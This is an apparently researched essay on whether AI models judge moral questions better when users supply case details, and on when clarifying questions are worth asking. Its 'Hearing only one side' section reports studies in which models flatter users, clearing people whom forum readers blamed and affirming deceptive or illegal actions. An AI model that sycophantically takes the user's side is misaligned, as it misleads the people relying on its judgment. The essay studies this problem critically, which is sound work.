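Recent replications cast doubt on the effect itself. Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research in 2024 and found no support for the effect. Even at the upper end of their estimate, identifying the victim explained only 0.3% of the variation in people's responses, according to FORRT. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans. The original found that people gave more when a single victim was identified, but not when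 a group was. In the replication, FORRT reports, people were no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one.

Neither replication repeated the experiments in which participants learned only that someone had been picked, so those results may still stand. But the more familiar claim, that people give more when they see a victim's name and face, now has much weaker support. This also weakens the case for keeping details out of moral questions, because if identifying a victim hardly affects how people respond, an assistant has less reason to worry that details about a particular friend will distort a user's judgment about lying.

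### How to tell whether a judgment has improved

The difference between people's abstract and concrete judgments in these experiments doesn't by itself show which were better. Either the 86% who denied that anyone in Universe A could be responsible or the 72% who blamed Bill might have been right. To know which answer was mistaken, researchers would need a standard that doesn't rely on either. Inarimori and colleagues sort explanations of the gap partly by whether the abstract or the concrete answer is supposed to be the error, and there are serious proposals of both kinds.

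Such a standard is easy to find in some fields. If people estimate the length of a line differently in two conditions, measuring the line shows which estimate was closer. Nobody can measure whether a lie was wrong, but weaker tests are available.

One test of whether people judge better is consistency. A person who thinks that nobody in Universe A is responsible, but that Bill, who lives there, is responsible, has made at least one mistake. If asking about cases led people to contradict themselves less, that would be some evidence in its favour. But people can become consistent by giving up the better of two beliefs. A voter in Tallahassee could have removed the contradiction by deciding that Black citizens shouldn't have equal rights after all, and Small and colleagues' donors became more consistent by giving less. *Sympathy and callousness* notes that what counts as consistent depends on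 one's moral views. A utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, will want people to value all lives alike, but others think it's fine to care more about some people than others.

Another test is whether a judgment survives reflection. Someone who calls a lie unforgivable while angry, and forgives it a week later, probably judged better the second time. Nichols and Knobe asked 19 people both the general and the particular question, pointed out any conflict, and asked which answer they would keep. Ten kept the general view that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the view that Bill was. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but it gives no sign that reflection clearly favours either answer. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, a survey of 5,268 people in 20 countries, gives a slight reason to trust the abstract answer, because more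 reflective participants were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will. However, reflective people may simply be more drawn to theories.

Many moral judgments include a prediction, and the strongest test checks those predictions against what later happens. Someone might approve of a lie to a friend because they expect the friend never to find out, or support a tax because they expect it to pay for hospitals. Researchers could ask one group for predictions about friends in general and another for predictions about a particular friend, then find out what happened. If the second group did better, that would be evidence for asking about the situation. The 1960 survey happens to contain an example. Anyone in Tallahassee who wanted to keep Black candidates off the ballot for fear of unrest could have checked that fear against recent events, because a Black candidate had campaigned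 for mayor a few months earlier and white residents had made no effort to stop him. This kind of test can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether people are entitled to keep what they earn.

### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

Rawls proposed a method that doesn't require deciding in advance whether principles or cases deserve more trust. A person starts with the moral principles they find plausible and their most confident judgments about cases. Where the two conflict, the person changes whichever they are less sure of, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium".

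Suppose a user believes that it's always wrong to lie to a friend, but also that it was fine to lie to keep a surprise party secret. They are more sure about the party, so they change the principle to allow lies that the friend would be glad of after learning everything. They then remember praising a friend's dull novel shortly before the friend quit a job to write full time. They had thought the praise was kind, but the friend wouldn't be glad of it, and the new principle seems right, so this time they keep the principle and change their mind about the case.

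The same method can be used on taxes. The philosophers Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols designed an experiment about whether people deserve income that comes from luck. As Giberson (2008) describes it, some participants considered whether it's fair for people to earn more solely because of genetic advantages, while others read about Amy and Beth, who both practise and want to be professional jazz singers. In *Is Desert in the Details?*, Freiman and Nichols predicted that people would be more likely to reject rewards for luck when the question was abstract. A user who found both views plausible would have to revise one of them. They might decide that a gifted singer doesn't fully deserve her higher fees, which would make it easier to justify taxing them, or that it's fair to be paid for a talent you were born with.

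Critics of reflective equilibrium point out that people who start from different beliefs may reach different results, each of them coherent. The method can also preserve a prejudice if someone is surer of it than of any principle that conflicts with it. Defenders can reply that the process should take in everything a person knows, including how they came to their judgments. Someone who learns that anger at one person can make them blame another has a reason to trust their angry judgments less. This makes prejudice harder to keep, though some people may still keep it.

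An assistant can help with this process without asking about the user's life. If a user states a principle about lying, the assistant can offer an invented case that seems to conflict with it and ask which the user would give up. A user who starts with a real lie can consider whether the principle that excuses it would also excuse lies they would resent being told.

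## Whether AI models judge better when given the facts

When a user answers "What was the lie about?", the assistant has more information, but its judgment improves only if it gives the new facts the right weight. It could miss a decisive fact, react to a detail that doesn't matter, or take the user's side just because the user is telling the story. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately, and mostly in models from 2024 and 2025.

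### Stated values and choices in cases

A model's answers to general questions might also reflect different values from its judgments of specific cases. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were each fairly consistent within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of short stories about wrongdoing, but that each model's answers to the questionnaire didn't match its answers about the stories.

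*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. Each model first filled in a 40-item questionnaire describing people with different priorities, such as someone who thinks everybody should have equal opportunities, and then responded to cases in which two of the values conflict. In one case, a country plans a huge water project that would make it dominant in its region but devastate the ecosystems of the countries downstream.

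GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed a value. The researchers then compared each value's standing relative to the others in the questionnaire with its relative standing in the cases.

| Value | What it covers | Average change from questionnaire to cases | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
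| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues describe this as a shift from abstract, system-oriented values to personal and practical ones. That description fits the fall in universalism and the rise in benevolence. It fits the changes in conformity and tradition less well, because these values are closely related in Schwartz's theory but moved in opposite directions.

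If assistants behave like this with users, an assistant asked whether taxes on the wealthy should rise might stress fairness to everyone, then give more weight to the family on hearing that the user's parents would have to sell the family farm. As with people's abstract and concrete judgments, the change wouldn't by itself show which answer was better. A model can approve of everything on the questionnaire but has to choose in the cases. Similarly, a person can sincerely believe in equal opportunity and still put their children first when the two conflict.

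The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers presented the case. When a prompt described an emergency, demanded an immediate choice and ruled out compromise, all ten models gave more weight to security and less to pleasure. A user who says they must decide within the hour might cause a similar but weaker shift.

A gap between a model's general statements and its particular choices could mean that its stated values have no connection to how it handles cases. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a connection inside six small open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each of ten values, including equality, integrity and curiosity, the researchers trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. They trained the probes only on abstract discussions of the value, then ran them on stories that expressed a value without naming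 it, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about the others. The same was true of written reasoning about decisions. So what a model encodes when it reads about integrity in general is also present, to some extent, when it reads about someone being honest or dishonest.

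The researchers also strengthened or weakened these patterns while the models were running. This changed how the models interpreted the stories and which options they chose, but not how they judged the abstract passages. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A more mundane explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the models already rated nearly all the abstract passages as clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant to a value. That left little room for change, whereas the researchers had removed such clear-cut items from the concrete tests. The evidence that general values carry over to cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stay fixed. Even so, a model can recognize that a story is about integrity and still give integrity the wrong weight.

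### How models weigh relevant facts

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, by Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer, measures how much small changes to moral dilemmas shift models' choices. The researchers tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

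Each model answered every version 60 times, with the wording and the order of the options varied. If a model chose to kill the leader in 18 of its 60 answers (30%) to the original, and in 24 (40%) when the hostages were family, its shift would be 10 percentage points. Most of the actual shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule. Models that were strict about the rules to begin with shifted about as much as the others.

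People's judgments shifted about as much as the models' did, but for different reasons. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with family or friends had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react to new details as they did. A developer could therefore find an assistant's general answers sensible and still not know how it would use a user's reply to a clarifying question.

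These results show that models respond to context, but not whether they respond well. All three variations gave the model more reason to break the rule, so a model that weighed the facts carefully and one that followed whatever the text emphasized would both have become more willing to break it. Variations that favoured keeping the rule would have helped to tell the two apart. Sauter and Schirmer note that they didn't test dialogue or let the models ask for clarification.

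Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, compared models' verdicts with people's. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, joining an illegal protest, euthanasia and killing to protect. The 101 participants, mostly French or Spanish, said whether they blamed the act, supported it or felt neutral. Each person judged 50 scenarios, so about 17 people judged each one. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night; 59% supported him and 18% blamed him.

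The researchers then built a system called COMETH to predict these judgments:

1. It groups scenarios about the same act by how people judged them, so that thefts most people excused are separate from thefts most people condemned.
2. A language model lists features that the scenarios in each group share, such as "food for family", without using moral terms.
3. The system learns from the scenarios how much each feature counts.
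4. Given a new scenario, it checks which features are present, picks the most likely group and predicts that group's most common judgment.

According to Morlat and colleagues, COMETH matched the majority's judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when they simply asked the same models for a verdict. Part of this difference has little to do with moral judgment, because the two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, often failed to answer with one of the three permitted words. Qwen3-Next-80B always used one of them, so its results give a fairer comparison.

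| Act | Qwen asked directly | Qwen used in COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Average | 45% | 59% |

COMETH improved agreement a great deal for stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect, but reduced it for both kinds of lie. Its features are phrases of two to five words. "Food for family" may capture most of what excuses a theft, but whether a lie is excusable could depend on what the friend would have wanted to know, which is harder to put in a short phrase. Agreement with most of 17 people is also a rough standard, since a majority can be wrong and another 17 people might have voted differently.

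Both methods gave the model the same scenarios, so the gains didn't come from extra facts. When asked directly, Qwen had all the facts the human judges had and still disagreed with most of them more than half the time. COMETH did better because it had learned from people's judgments how much each feature should count. When the researchers left out that learning step, agreement typically fell to between a third and a half of its former level. This supports Kilov and colleagues' distinction between identifying relevant considerations and weighing them. An assistant could ask a good question about a lie and still misjudge how much the answer matters.

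### Details that shouldn't matter

A user's reply usually contains more than the assistant asked for. Someone explaining a lie may also mention the rain and a horrible journey home. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such details change models' moral judgments. The team collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short texts and half pictures, which were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the question. In one unpleasant text, a drunk man at a railway station grabs your sleeve and smells so bad that you try to hold your breath. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from their usual duties.

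They tried the texts on GPT-4.1 and three small open models. In one experiment, the models judged 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong after reading one of the texts. These were the average probabilities that a model called an action wrong:

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | Nearly 100% |
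| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |

The numbers are alarming, but the set-up probably exaggerates the danger to an ordinary conversation. The researchers put the text in the system prompt, where developers normally give a model its instructions, and described the experience as the model's own. A model could take this as a request to play someone who has just had an unpleasant encounter. In an ordinary conversation, the irrelevant details would be about the user.

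In a second experiment, the text was part of the question, and the model chose what to do in a dilemma. When one option was clearly right, GPT-4.1 chose it 100% of the time without a distractor and 98.6% after an unpleasant one. Llama's rate fell from 96% to 66% after an unpleasant text, but it also fell to 75% after a neutral one, so most of the drop came from adding any story. When both options broke a moral rule, distractors moved GPT-4.1's probabilities by 10 to 11 points on average, and the small models' by 15 to 21. An assistant is more likely to ask for details when a question is hard, which is also when irrelevant details seem to distort its judgment most.

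The texts also changed verdicts on 250 long posts about real disputes. Of the three tests, this one is the closest to a user explaining a quarrel. Some verdicts became up to 28 points more or less likely on average, but the direction varied from model to model. A developer could correct for a model that always became harsher after an unpleasant detail, but inconsistent shifts are harder to fix.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to them. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before it answered didn't help much either. In one case it used a detail that was meant to be irrelevant, reasoning that an earlier unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood.

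Shaw and colleagues suggest that applications gather facts and make decisions in separate stages, and that the prompt be cut down to the core facts of the case. An assistant could do this by asking about the lie, writing a short neutral summary, and judging only the summary. If it shows the summary to the user, they can correct it. But the assistant still has to decide what to leave out, and a model that treats every detail as relevant may leave in too much.

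### Hearing only one side

An assistant that asks about a quarrel hears only the user's side, whereas a court hears from both parties. The user may leave out facts that make them look bad, and the assistant may be too ready to agree with what they do say.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem using posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2,000 posts by people the readers had blamed and 2,000 by people they had cleared. On average, the models cleared 42% of the people readers had blamed, with rates from 18% to 65% across models. One person had found no bins in a park and left their bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top reply said that visitors to parks without bins are expected to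 take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Missing information can't explain this difference, because the forum's readers also had only the author's account. They noticed when it didn't excuse the author, which the models often failed to do. The readers aren't always right, and people who enjoy judging strangers may be harsher than most. But in a separate test using open-ended requests for advice, the models also accepted the user's description of the situation in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

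A stricter test gives a model the same dispute twice, told once from each side. On the forum, clearing the author means that the other person is to blame, so a model that clears both narrators contradicts itself, whether or not the readers were right. In a later version of their 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues reported that models cleared both sides in 48% of disputes on average. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both people requires inconsistent moral judgments. The test has a small weakness, because a model may mean only "you did nothing wrong", which is true of both people in some quarrels.

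The problem may be smaller in models that reason before they answer. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project, Wang (2026) found less of this two-sided flattery in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Training also matters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, a small open model, at several stages of its training. Just before the model was trained to imitate example replies, it validated about 5% of the posters whom forum readers had blamed. Afterwards it validated 62%. Further training on preferences between replies, which people often blame for sycophancy, lowered this to 52%.

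All these tests give the model the whole story at once. In a clarifying exchange, the story comes out bit by bit as the assistant responds, which may make its judgement worse. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) revealed forum disputes in stages to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one condition the model only read the account, and in another it talked with a simulated user who supplied the same evidence. Talking produced a persistent bias in the user's favour. Simulated users who conceded some fault got more reassurance, while those who defended themselves got more sympathy at the other person's expense. With both, the models played down how the other person had reacted. The users' manner changed what the models told them, though it may not have changed the final verdict much.

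This is the closest existing evidence on clarifying questions, and it is discouraging. The silent reader had all the facts from the conversation, so the difference came from taking part in it. Newer and larger models may do better, though some 2025 models had a similar problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them more agreeable or noncommittal when replying to a user than when evaluating the same action or opinion independently. *SyPS* (2026) adds that tests with neutral wording may underestimate the problem, because real users often sound confident or upset, or want validation.

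Some parts of a user's story are hard to classify as fact or spin. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) added sentences such as "They've done this kind of thing before" to forum posts without changing the events described. If a friend really has betrayed someone's confidence several times, that is relevant to whether it was wrong to lie to the friend. But an angry person might also say this about a friend who did it once. The assistant can't check, so it should say that its verdict depends on the claim, or ask what happened the other times.

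An assistant that knows few details of a conflict is less able to take the user's side. Asking for details weakens that protection, but a question can also bring out part of the other side's account. For example, "What would your friend say happened?" invites facts that the user wouldn't otherwise mention. A model can also hear one side without taking it. In one of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments, as The Decoder describes it, people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight rounds. In the example shown, the person had left a sibling out of an invitation. The sycophantic model praised how they had communicated, while the non-sycophantic one called the exclusion unjustified and pushed them to consider the other person's perspective.

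Another option is to retell the user's story in the third person. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which a model rewrites a first-person post as a story about "Person A", keeping every material fact, and the researchers check whether the verdict stays the same. An assistant could run this check on itself before replying. This would reduce bias toward the user, but it couldn't restore anything the user had left out.

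### Testing questions directly

A fact is most likely to improve a model's judgment when it would change the verdict no matter who reported it, such as the fact that the friend was in danger. Many of the facts relevant to the tax question are like this, since naming a country or a rate doesn't make anyone look better. A reply is most likely to bias the model when it mostly conveys how the user feels or whom they blame. The answer to "What was the lie about?" will often contain both kinds of information, and none of these experiments measures whether the improvement or the bias is larger.

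An experiment could measure this by asking the same abstract question with and without a clarifying exchange:

1. Researchers recruit pairs of friends, one of whom told the other a lie that has since come out. They collect both accounts and any messages from the time.
2. A panel reads everything and decides how wrong the lie was and what the liar should do now.
3. The liar asks an assistant, "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" By random assignment, the assistant answers at once, asks up to three questions first, or answers after reading a neutral summary of all the facts.
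4. Panel members, who don't know which version they are reading, judge whether the reply would lead this person to the right conclusion about their lie.

The third version is needed to separate the value of the facts from the harm done by how the assistant learned them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the panel approves 60% of the immediate answers, 70% of the answers given after asking questions and 85% of the answers based on the summary. The facts would then raise approval by 25 percentage points, but the user's omissions and the assistant's bias would remove 15 of them. Better questions or less sycophancy might recover some of that loss. If the panel approved only 55% of the answers given after asking questions, asking would have done more harm than good, even though the facts themselves were valuable.

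A fourth group could answer questions about irrelevant details, such as what day it was. If their answers also got worse, the extra text or the friendly conversation would be part of the cause. The deceived friend could also describe the lie to the assistant, to test whether its verdict depends on who is talking.

The choice of lies would greatly affect the result. If the usual verdict is right for 90% of the lies people tell their friends, an assistant that always gives it will be right 90% of the time, and asking questions can raise its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A forum for disputed cases, like Schauer's courts, would supply too many exceptions and make asking look more useful than it is. Researchers would also have to decide how to score lies on which the panel disagrees. They could count only the lies with a majority verdict, but those are probably the easier ones, where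 a model needs the facts least.

For the tax question, the panel would need economists who know the country and the proposal, and it should include people with different politics. The panelists could score whether the reply gets the likely revenue and side effects right and draws the correct conclusion from the values the user stated.

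## When a question is worth the user's time

The facts of a case can improve an assistant's answer, but supplying them takes the user time and can mean revealing something private. An assistant should therefore ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the user's time and any loss of privacy. The benefit is how much better the reply would be than the best one the assistant could give without asking.

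### A worked example

Suppose someone asks whether it's wrong to lie to a friend. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they mean a lie told for their own convenience, and a 30% chance that they mean one told to spare the friend pointless pain. An answer that fits their situation is worth 10 points. One that doesn't is worth −5, since it may leave them feeling guilty for no good reason. The numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison:

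| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier situation | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) | 5.5 |
| Give a conditional answer | Assumed: 2 points lost to extra length and to users choosing the wrong branch | 8 |
| Ask, if everyone replies | 10 − cost of asking | 10 − cost |
| Ask, if one user in five leaves without replying | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − cost of asking | 8 − cost |

Knowing which lie the user means is worth 4.5 points more than guessing, but only 2 points more than giving a conditional answer. Asking is therefore best only if the question itself subtracts less than 2 points. An assistant that compares asking only with guessing will ask too often.

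If one user in five leaves without replying and gets nothing, asking can't be better than giving the conditional answer, however small the burden on the user. Asking would still be better than guessing if that burden were less than 2.5 points.

The table also assumes that the answer always fits once the user has replied. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that it sometimes won't, because the user may tell the story selectively and the model's answer may favour them. If only 90% of the answers fitted, asking would be worth 8.5 points before any deduction for the user's time, even if everyone replied. Asking would then beat the conditional answer only if that deduction were less than half a point.

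With these scores, guessing beats the conditional answer once the assistant is more than about 87% sure of the situation. Someone who asks about taxes on the wealthy probably means their own country, which the assistant can often work out from the conversation. If it is 95% sure, a guess is worth 9.25 points, so it should say which country it is assuming and answer the question.

Higher stakes favour asking. Suppose an ill-fitting answer loses 50 points because the lie might be hiding a danger from the friend. Guessing then scores −8. The conditional answer falls from 8 to 2 if its earlier 2-point loss came entirely from users choosing the wrong branch, which would mean about 13% of them did so. Asking still scores 8, minus the points deducted for asking, even if one user in five leaves. But this counts users who leave as zero, which looks too generous here because they may go ahead and tell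 the lie. The assistant could reduce that risk by putting a one-sentence warning before its question.

### Answering first and asking afterwards

An assistant can also guess and then ask, so that users who leave still get an answer. If four in five reply, this is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.5, or 9.1 points, before subtracting anything for the inconvenience of being asked. But fewer people will probably reply once they have an answer. Guessing and then asking beats the conditional answer only if more than about 56% of users reply, or a higher share once the inconvenience is counted.

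A conditional answer followed by an optional question may work better. Users who can tell which branch applies to them can stop there and keep the 8 points, while the rest may decide that a reply is worth the effort. Everyone has to read the extra sentence, but only users who expect to benefit have to write anything.

Each further question must also be worth the user's time, and the first answer has usually removed much of the uncertainty. If the user's first reply leaves the assistant 95% sure of the situation, a second question can add at most 0.75 points. A score like ClarifyDelphi's can help find the question whose answer would most change the verdict, but the user must also be able to answer it. "How much money would the tax raise?" could decide the tax question, but most users don't know the answer, so asking them would waste their time.

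### Users with unusual needs

An average score can hide who gains and who loses. Take the earlier example of 1,000 people asking whether it's wrong to lie to a friend, of whom 900 are students or idly curious and 100 feel guilty about a particular lie. Suppose a short essay on honesty is worth 10 points to each of the 900 and −5 to each of the 100, while a conditional answer is worth 8 to everyone. The essay has the higher average, 8.5, but compared with the conditional answer, the 900 gain only 2 points each and the 100 lose 13 each.

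Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off between the burden of questions and the needs of unusual users. One of their examples is a traveller who asks for an itinerary without mentioning a budget. The model works as follows:

1. The request leaves open a number of yes-or-no preferences, such as whether to visit each of ten expensive attractions.
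2. Each user belongs to one of two groups. One group starts with "yes" to everything and the other with "no" to everything. Each preference then flips with a fixed probability, so a traveller on a tight budget may still want one expensive dinner.
3. The assistant knows the size of each group and how often preferences flip, but it doesn't know which group the user belongs to. It can ask about individual preferences and infer the group from the replies.
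4. It asks about some preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is the total number of preferences, minus the number of questions, minus the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are the same size, and 10% of preferences flip. An assistant that asks nothing will get half right, for a benefit of 5. One question raises the expected benefit to about 7.4, because the reply is a strong clue to the other nine. A second question lowers it to about 6.6. If 40% of preferences flip, the first reply reveals so little that asking reduces the benefit from 5 to about 4.7. Park and colleagues prove that, with equal groups and more than two preferences, the best number of questions is one at some flip rates and zero at others.

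Groups of unequal size make asking less attractive. Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority, and 10% of preferences flip as before. These are the expected benefits:

| Users | Ask nothing | Ask two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Minority | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Average | 8.2 | 7.0 |

Asking nothing gives the better average result, and it also beats asking one question. But the assistant then assumes everyone shares the majority's preferences, so minority users get answers suited to the majority. The assistant could serve them just as easily if it knew which group they were in. In some versions of the model, the majority is so large that asking nothing gives the best average result at every flip rate.

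A developer who cares about inequality can score the policies differently. Park and colleagues use a standard formula from economics, in which a user with benefit U contributes U^(1−γ)/(1−γ) to the total. A higher γ gives more weight to the worst-off users. At γ = 0, the formula adds up everyone's benefits. At γ = 2, each user contributes −1/U, so very low benefits count heavily against a policy. Applying this to the group averages in the table gives −0.20 for asking nothing and about −0.14 for asking two questions, so asking two questions becomes the better policy. Park and colleagues instead apply the formula to each user's actual outcome, which also accounts for bad luck within a group.

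In the model, giving more weight to the worst-off by raising γ can first increase the best number of questions and then reduce it to zero. This is because only the worst outcome matters at the extreme. If the assistant has to guess anything, all its guesses could be wrong for some user, and asking about everything would use up the whole benefit. An assistant that gives more weight to the worst-off may also hedge, for example by putting a few cheap attractions into an expensive itinerary.

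Park and colleagues then tried the idea on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and set the burden of each question at 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit but left substantial inequality, because the guesses favoured majority tastes. The best number rose to nine with γ at 5, and to all ten with γ at 10. It didn't fall back to zero here, because the burden of each question was small enough that a user who answered all ten kept a benefit of 7.

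Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the assistant knows the distribution of preferences exactly and that every user finds questions equally burdensome. For value questions, the model also lacks an equivalent of a conditional answer, because the assistant must settle on one value for each preference. It also defines a good reply as one that matches what the user wants, whereas someone asking about a lie may need to hear something unwelcome. The result applies better to facts about the user's situation than to their opinions.

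Users in unusual situations may also face the most risk in answering questions. General advice that friends should be open about who they are is bad for the gay man whose friends might report him to the police. But he also has the most to lose from explaining his circumstances to a chatbot. The assistant can give him what he needs without a question by adding "unless telling them would put you in danger" to its answer.

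### OpenAI's guideline

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly requires the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble a question causes the user. Before asking, the assistant should look for the missing information in the conversation or in trusted sources. It "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what information would improve the answer, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

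In the examples in OpenAI's document, if someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York, name that city in its answer and offer to cover another Rochester. Asking which one they mean counts as a violation. But if someone asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask whether they mean the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team, unless it remembers which one they support. It should also ask before writing a Valentine's card, because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation".

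Only the user knows the details of the lie, as with the Valentine's card, but there is a usual answer that the user can easily correct, as with Rochester. A generic card is nearly useless to someone writing to their own husband, but a principle about lying can help someone with a particular lie in mind. So the guideline seems to favour answering first and inviting details afterwards.

In OpenAI's examples of political questions, the assistant doesn't ask for facts. The model reply about taxes on the wealthy ends without a question. For "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI accepted two replies. In one, the assistant offers to present various perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it summarizes the two sides and asks for the user's view. The user's answers might reveal their purpose or opinions, but probably not much about what affirmative action does.

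The October 2026 version seems to keep the general approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. By his account, a model should cover all the possibilities of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

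These accounts don't establish whether "take a stab" is still the default. OpenAI changed some defaults, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Covering all the possibilities would be a slightly different policy from making one informed guess, and would favour a conditional answer to the lie question.

### How often models ask

Older models almost never asked clarifying questions. Between 80% and 95% of all responses were answers with no clarifying question or refusal. Su and Cardie found that many of these models could recognize ambiguity when told to look for it, though GPT-4 flagged only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions.

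Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. The passages raised their average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones, but didn't help them recognize ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, instead of using them to find its other possible meanings. An assistant that looks up the evidence on wealth taxes might similarly be less likely to notice that "the wealthy" is ambiguous.

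Su and Cardie blame training that rewards models for answers people rate as helpful. If raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions, a model can learn not to mention an ambiguity it would identify if prompted. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models in different ways.

It's also unclear how many of the missing questions would have been worth asking. The ambiguous questions had an average of about 4.3 meanings. If these were equally likely, a guess would match the user's meaning only about 23% of the time and would average −1.5 points on the scores used above. In practice, one meaning is often much more common than the others, so guessing that one would do better. Su and Cardie also sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that answered several meanings in turn would presumably have counted as an answer. The models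 rarely asked for clarification, but some may have dealt with the ambiguity by covering several meanings.

All ten models are now old. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and include Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 models. By October 2026, OpenAI had retired even GPT-5.5, a later model, from ChatGPT. Current assistants may ask more questions. Park and colleagues write that many of the best chatbots now ask for more information when a request leaves out details, but they reproduce only one example, from ChatGPT, which can't show how often chatbots ask or how much their behaviour has changed.

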